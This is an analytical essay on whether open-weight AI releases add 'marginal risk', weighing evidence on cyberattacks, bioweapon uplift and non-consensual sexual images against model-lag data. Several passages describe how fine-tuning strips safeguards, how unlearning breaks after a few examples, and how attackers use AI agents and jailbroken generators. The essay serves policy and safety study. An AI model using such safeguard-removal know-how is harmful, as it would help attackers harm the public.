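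The argument for such rules is that if a terrorist can already get help from a badly protected model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one may cost money without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely establish the facts this argument depends on. It has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and companies can be unsure even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it could not say for certain whether the model had passed a threshold.

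Even with perfect information, the total risk might rise. Wrongdoers may not know about the more dangerous model, or may find it hard to switch to, particularly if the model they use is closed and the alternative is open. They may also achieve more with two models than with either alone. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because two badly protected chatbots expose more people to bad medical advice than one.

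Nobody can recall open weights, so a capable open-weight release could give closed developers a permanent reason to relax their safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it releases models below its critical threshold, and that its decisions could lead companies that compare themselves with Meta to lower their own protections. Open-weight and closed developers can then each point to what the other group's models already allow and conclude that their own models add little risk.

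Tort law has dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other mines. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable.

### Rejecting the test outright

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects the concept. The post is mostly about building advanced AI, but its argument also applies to releasing model weights. The writer imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would obviously not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The writer concludes that developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that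 thinking in terms of marginal risk makes their failure to do so look normal.

Other fields sometimes consider marginal risk too. Williams and colleagues observe that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated. European transport regulators also use a relative standard, which raises safety by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing practice. Using the least careful competitor as the baseline lowers safety instead.

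The post also points out that a developer whose model would add too much risk can reach the same level of risk through several smaller releases, each of which passes. In the invented example, with a limit of 10% per release, a model that would add 21% fails, but two successive releases that add 10% each pass.

One commenter disputes that anyone justifies building advanced AI this way, arguing that people at companies such as Anthropic believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. The writer replies that the criticism concerns the concept's role in institutions, not particular people's motives.

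Another commenter disputes the post's arithmetic. The writer had suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. The commenter imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 90% chance that the first such AI is not safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The writer accepted the correction and agreed that the rough calculation works better when the risks are small.

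The correction undermines the post's arithmetic but supports its main argument. Each of the three developers could truthfully report a marginal risk of under three percentage points, given that the other two are going ahead, even if disaster were almost certain. Only an agreement among all three would reduce the risk much, and no single developer's marginal figure would show that. This is a good reason not to treat a low marginal risk as permission to proceed. It is a weaker objection to the narrower use the NTIA intended, which was to decide whether the law should treat open models differently from closed ones. If closed models pose an equal danger, banning open weights will leave that danger in place and lose the benefits of openness.

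### A version for open-weight developers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a more detailed version of the method, adapted for open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best closed models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in rules it can meet.

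Tse and colleagues keep the comparison with existing tools and closed models, while noting that most evaluations still fail to make it. Their main change is that they would have open-weight developers test the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced attacker could make, whereas a closed model can be tested with its safeguards in place, as its users will encounter it. Before release, open-weight developers would fine-tune the model for harm, edit its weights and remove its protections. Tse and colleagues also expect the danger thresholds for open weights to be lower, because ordinary users need no skill to misuse a model once a professional team has removed the safeguards and posted the result online.

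Scrutiny depends on how the model compares with the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them should receive the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort but reintroduces the problem of a moving baseline. As closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities will qualify for less scrutiny each year, whether or not society has become better at coping with those abilities.

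Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with "red lines", outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats that they consider unacceptable whatever competitors have released. They say a developer should re-evaluate any model that crosses one before releasing it. For models that cross none, they prefer gradual release to a single decision to release or withhold. They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners examined first. Z.AI then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

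To address accumulation, they ask developers to review periodically whether the growth in capabilities across releases calls for a different threshold. They also tie the threshold to how much harm a society can absorb, so a model that is acceptable in a well-defended country might not be acceptable in a poorly defended one. However, downloadable weights reach both countries at once, and each developer conducts its own review, even though it can see its own releases far better than all developers' releases combined.

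## What does the evidence show about the risk that open weights add?

Concordia AI and Z.AI would give an open-weight model more scrutiny the closer it comes to the best closed models, and the leading open-weight models are now only months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight release since 2024 on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. It was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days.

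The lag is longer in cyberattack skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of a closed model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

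| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo (best US model) | 175 days at release |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. On AISI's tests, it has narrowed from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But on Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro was this November.

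The lag matters for the choice of baseline because an open-weight release that only matches an existing closed model adds no new ability. It offers the same abilities without the closed model's safeguards, so the added risk depends on how well those safeguards were working. AISI also treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. However, the length of the lag is a poor measure of the difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

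### Cyberattacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that using open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk beyond that from closed models and older tools such as fuzzers. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open-weight models this way. They also doubted that closed models offered much more protection, because a company monitoring its users cannot easily tell whether someone looking for flaws is an attacker or a defender. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between offence and defence.

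Defenders have kept that access, and using it can be cheap. In *When AI leaves the lab*, British officials describe spending £13,000 on AI use in a month to find weaknesses across nine government organisations. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses. But in *One does not simply defend agentically*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that even with access, defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, a senior technologist there, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable.

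On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that directs AI agents and was designed for testing an organisation's own defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October. The centre said attacks had become cheaper largely because these tools were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

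This is good evidence that open-weight models are contributing to real attacks, but it doesn't show how much. The resellers sell illicit access to closed models, and Martin doesn't say how many attackers used those and how many used open-weight models. Without open weights, some attackers would presumably have bought resold access instead. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* uses a closed product, Claude Code, to illustrate how much less skill an attacker now needs.

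Open-weight models may add risk by making attacks cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. DeepSeek's model also got less far, but an attacker who tries thousands of targets may not need the best model. Lawfare argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for some attack tasks, but notes that an earlier Kimi model was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws.

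The 2024 verdict concerned the search for flaws, so the November report does not test it directly. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against treating different cyber threats as one. Their low rating for flaw-finding could still be right even if open-weight models considerably increase attacks on badly protected organisations.

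Evidence on flaw-finding itself is mixed. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that by mid-November 2026 the year's count of newly recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, credits AI with most of the increase and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws. A steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws. Yet Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials said in early November that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with discoveries.

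These totals also don't measure the effect of open weights, because defenders using closed models find many of the flaws. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's published list of flaws found by its models and counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The software precedent favours openness when flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them, but here flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed.

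Moonshot evidently thought its model could add to the danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking material from the training data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

Whether this counts as a low-risk release depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro scores 9.5 points lower on the test than the model Moonshot could have published, but 48 points higher than Kimi K3, which people could already download. The cut therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot's frankness but notes that the figures come from a launch post, not a technical report. The test also doesn't measure how many attacks occur, and the rise that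 British officials described began before these weights were public.

### Biological weapons

The 2024 evidence on biological weapons came from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton and colleagues at RAND had small teams play attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Kapoor and colleagues cited this result and a similar one from another study, and added that access to information might not be the main barrier to such an attack.

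RAND's study used the internet as its baseline, so it measured the risk added by language models, not by publishing their weights. The result is also old, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, a skill that written plans like those in RAND's study do not test.

Results from later trials varied by task. In a trial Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people with the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which those with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks. Better plans are a reason for concern, but they do not show that a beginner could carry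 them out.

Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried more directly to measure the risk that open weights add. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker who has technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. On Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, publication makes the most difference to attackers of this kind.

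The altered model almost never refused a request. In biology, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. It did worse than o3 at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers did not think the model had reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss without being altered.

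Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. If anything, their comparison overstates the addition, because they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way. But they were assessing their own employer's product, and they tested the model's answers rather than what people could do with them. They also used the models available in mid-2025 as their baseline, which leaves the result open to the "boiling frog" objection that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

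The baseline has changed a lot since then. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's attack or dual-use biology tasks. In mid-2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" capability in biology. Open-weight models have therefore probably passed that level, though better test scores are not evidence of an attack.

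### Sexual images made without consent

The case that open weights add a large risk has been strongest for sexual images of real people and of children. Kapoor and colleagues called the risk from fake intimate images considerable in 2024, citing Graphika, a company that studies online networks, among other sources. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that takes skill. Once someone had fine-tuned an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, people without expertise could use it easily, and many of these generators ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several incidents with identifiable victims, but could not do the same for automated flaw-finding.

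Thiel and colleagues published the main early study of synthetic child sexual abuse images in 2023, and the pattern that concerned them has since become established. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, agree with the Report's 2025 update that modified open-weight generators are now the most common tools for making these images. Offenders' choice of these tools is strong evidence that open weights add risk if the alternative is Photoshop or a closed service with working safeguards.

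Closed services do not always have working safeguards, and they can cause the same harm as open-weight models on a large scale until their owners step in. By 2020, before the current generation of image models, people had used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X, where people were using Grok, and xAI restricted the feature.

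Open-weight image generators have added a great deal of harm compared with a pre-AI baseline, but the next one may add little beyond what models already on people's computers can do, unless it is noticeably easier to use or more realistic. Kapoor and colleagues thought it impractical to stop general image models from spreading, but they supported action against versions tailored to make harmful images and against the distribution of those images.

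### How far can developers lower the risk before release?

Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, and recent studies have found that it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

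Filtering did not work for gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable closed model without this reduction. However, Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology. Halving the material is also a much weaker measure than removing it, so gpt-oss's test results are not strong evidence against thorough filtering.

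Filtering seems best suited to biology, where developers can remove a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues find it less effective against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, and consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack skills from defensive ones in computer security. The good results from filtering data at the start of training may not carry over to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that it uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so material left out of the later training may still have been in the base model's data. Even a thoroughly filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it later, for example through a search tool.

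Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering or to forget what it has learned, but these methods are much less dependable. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them expensive. The expense could deter individuals acting alone, but people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.
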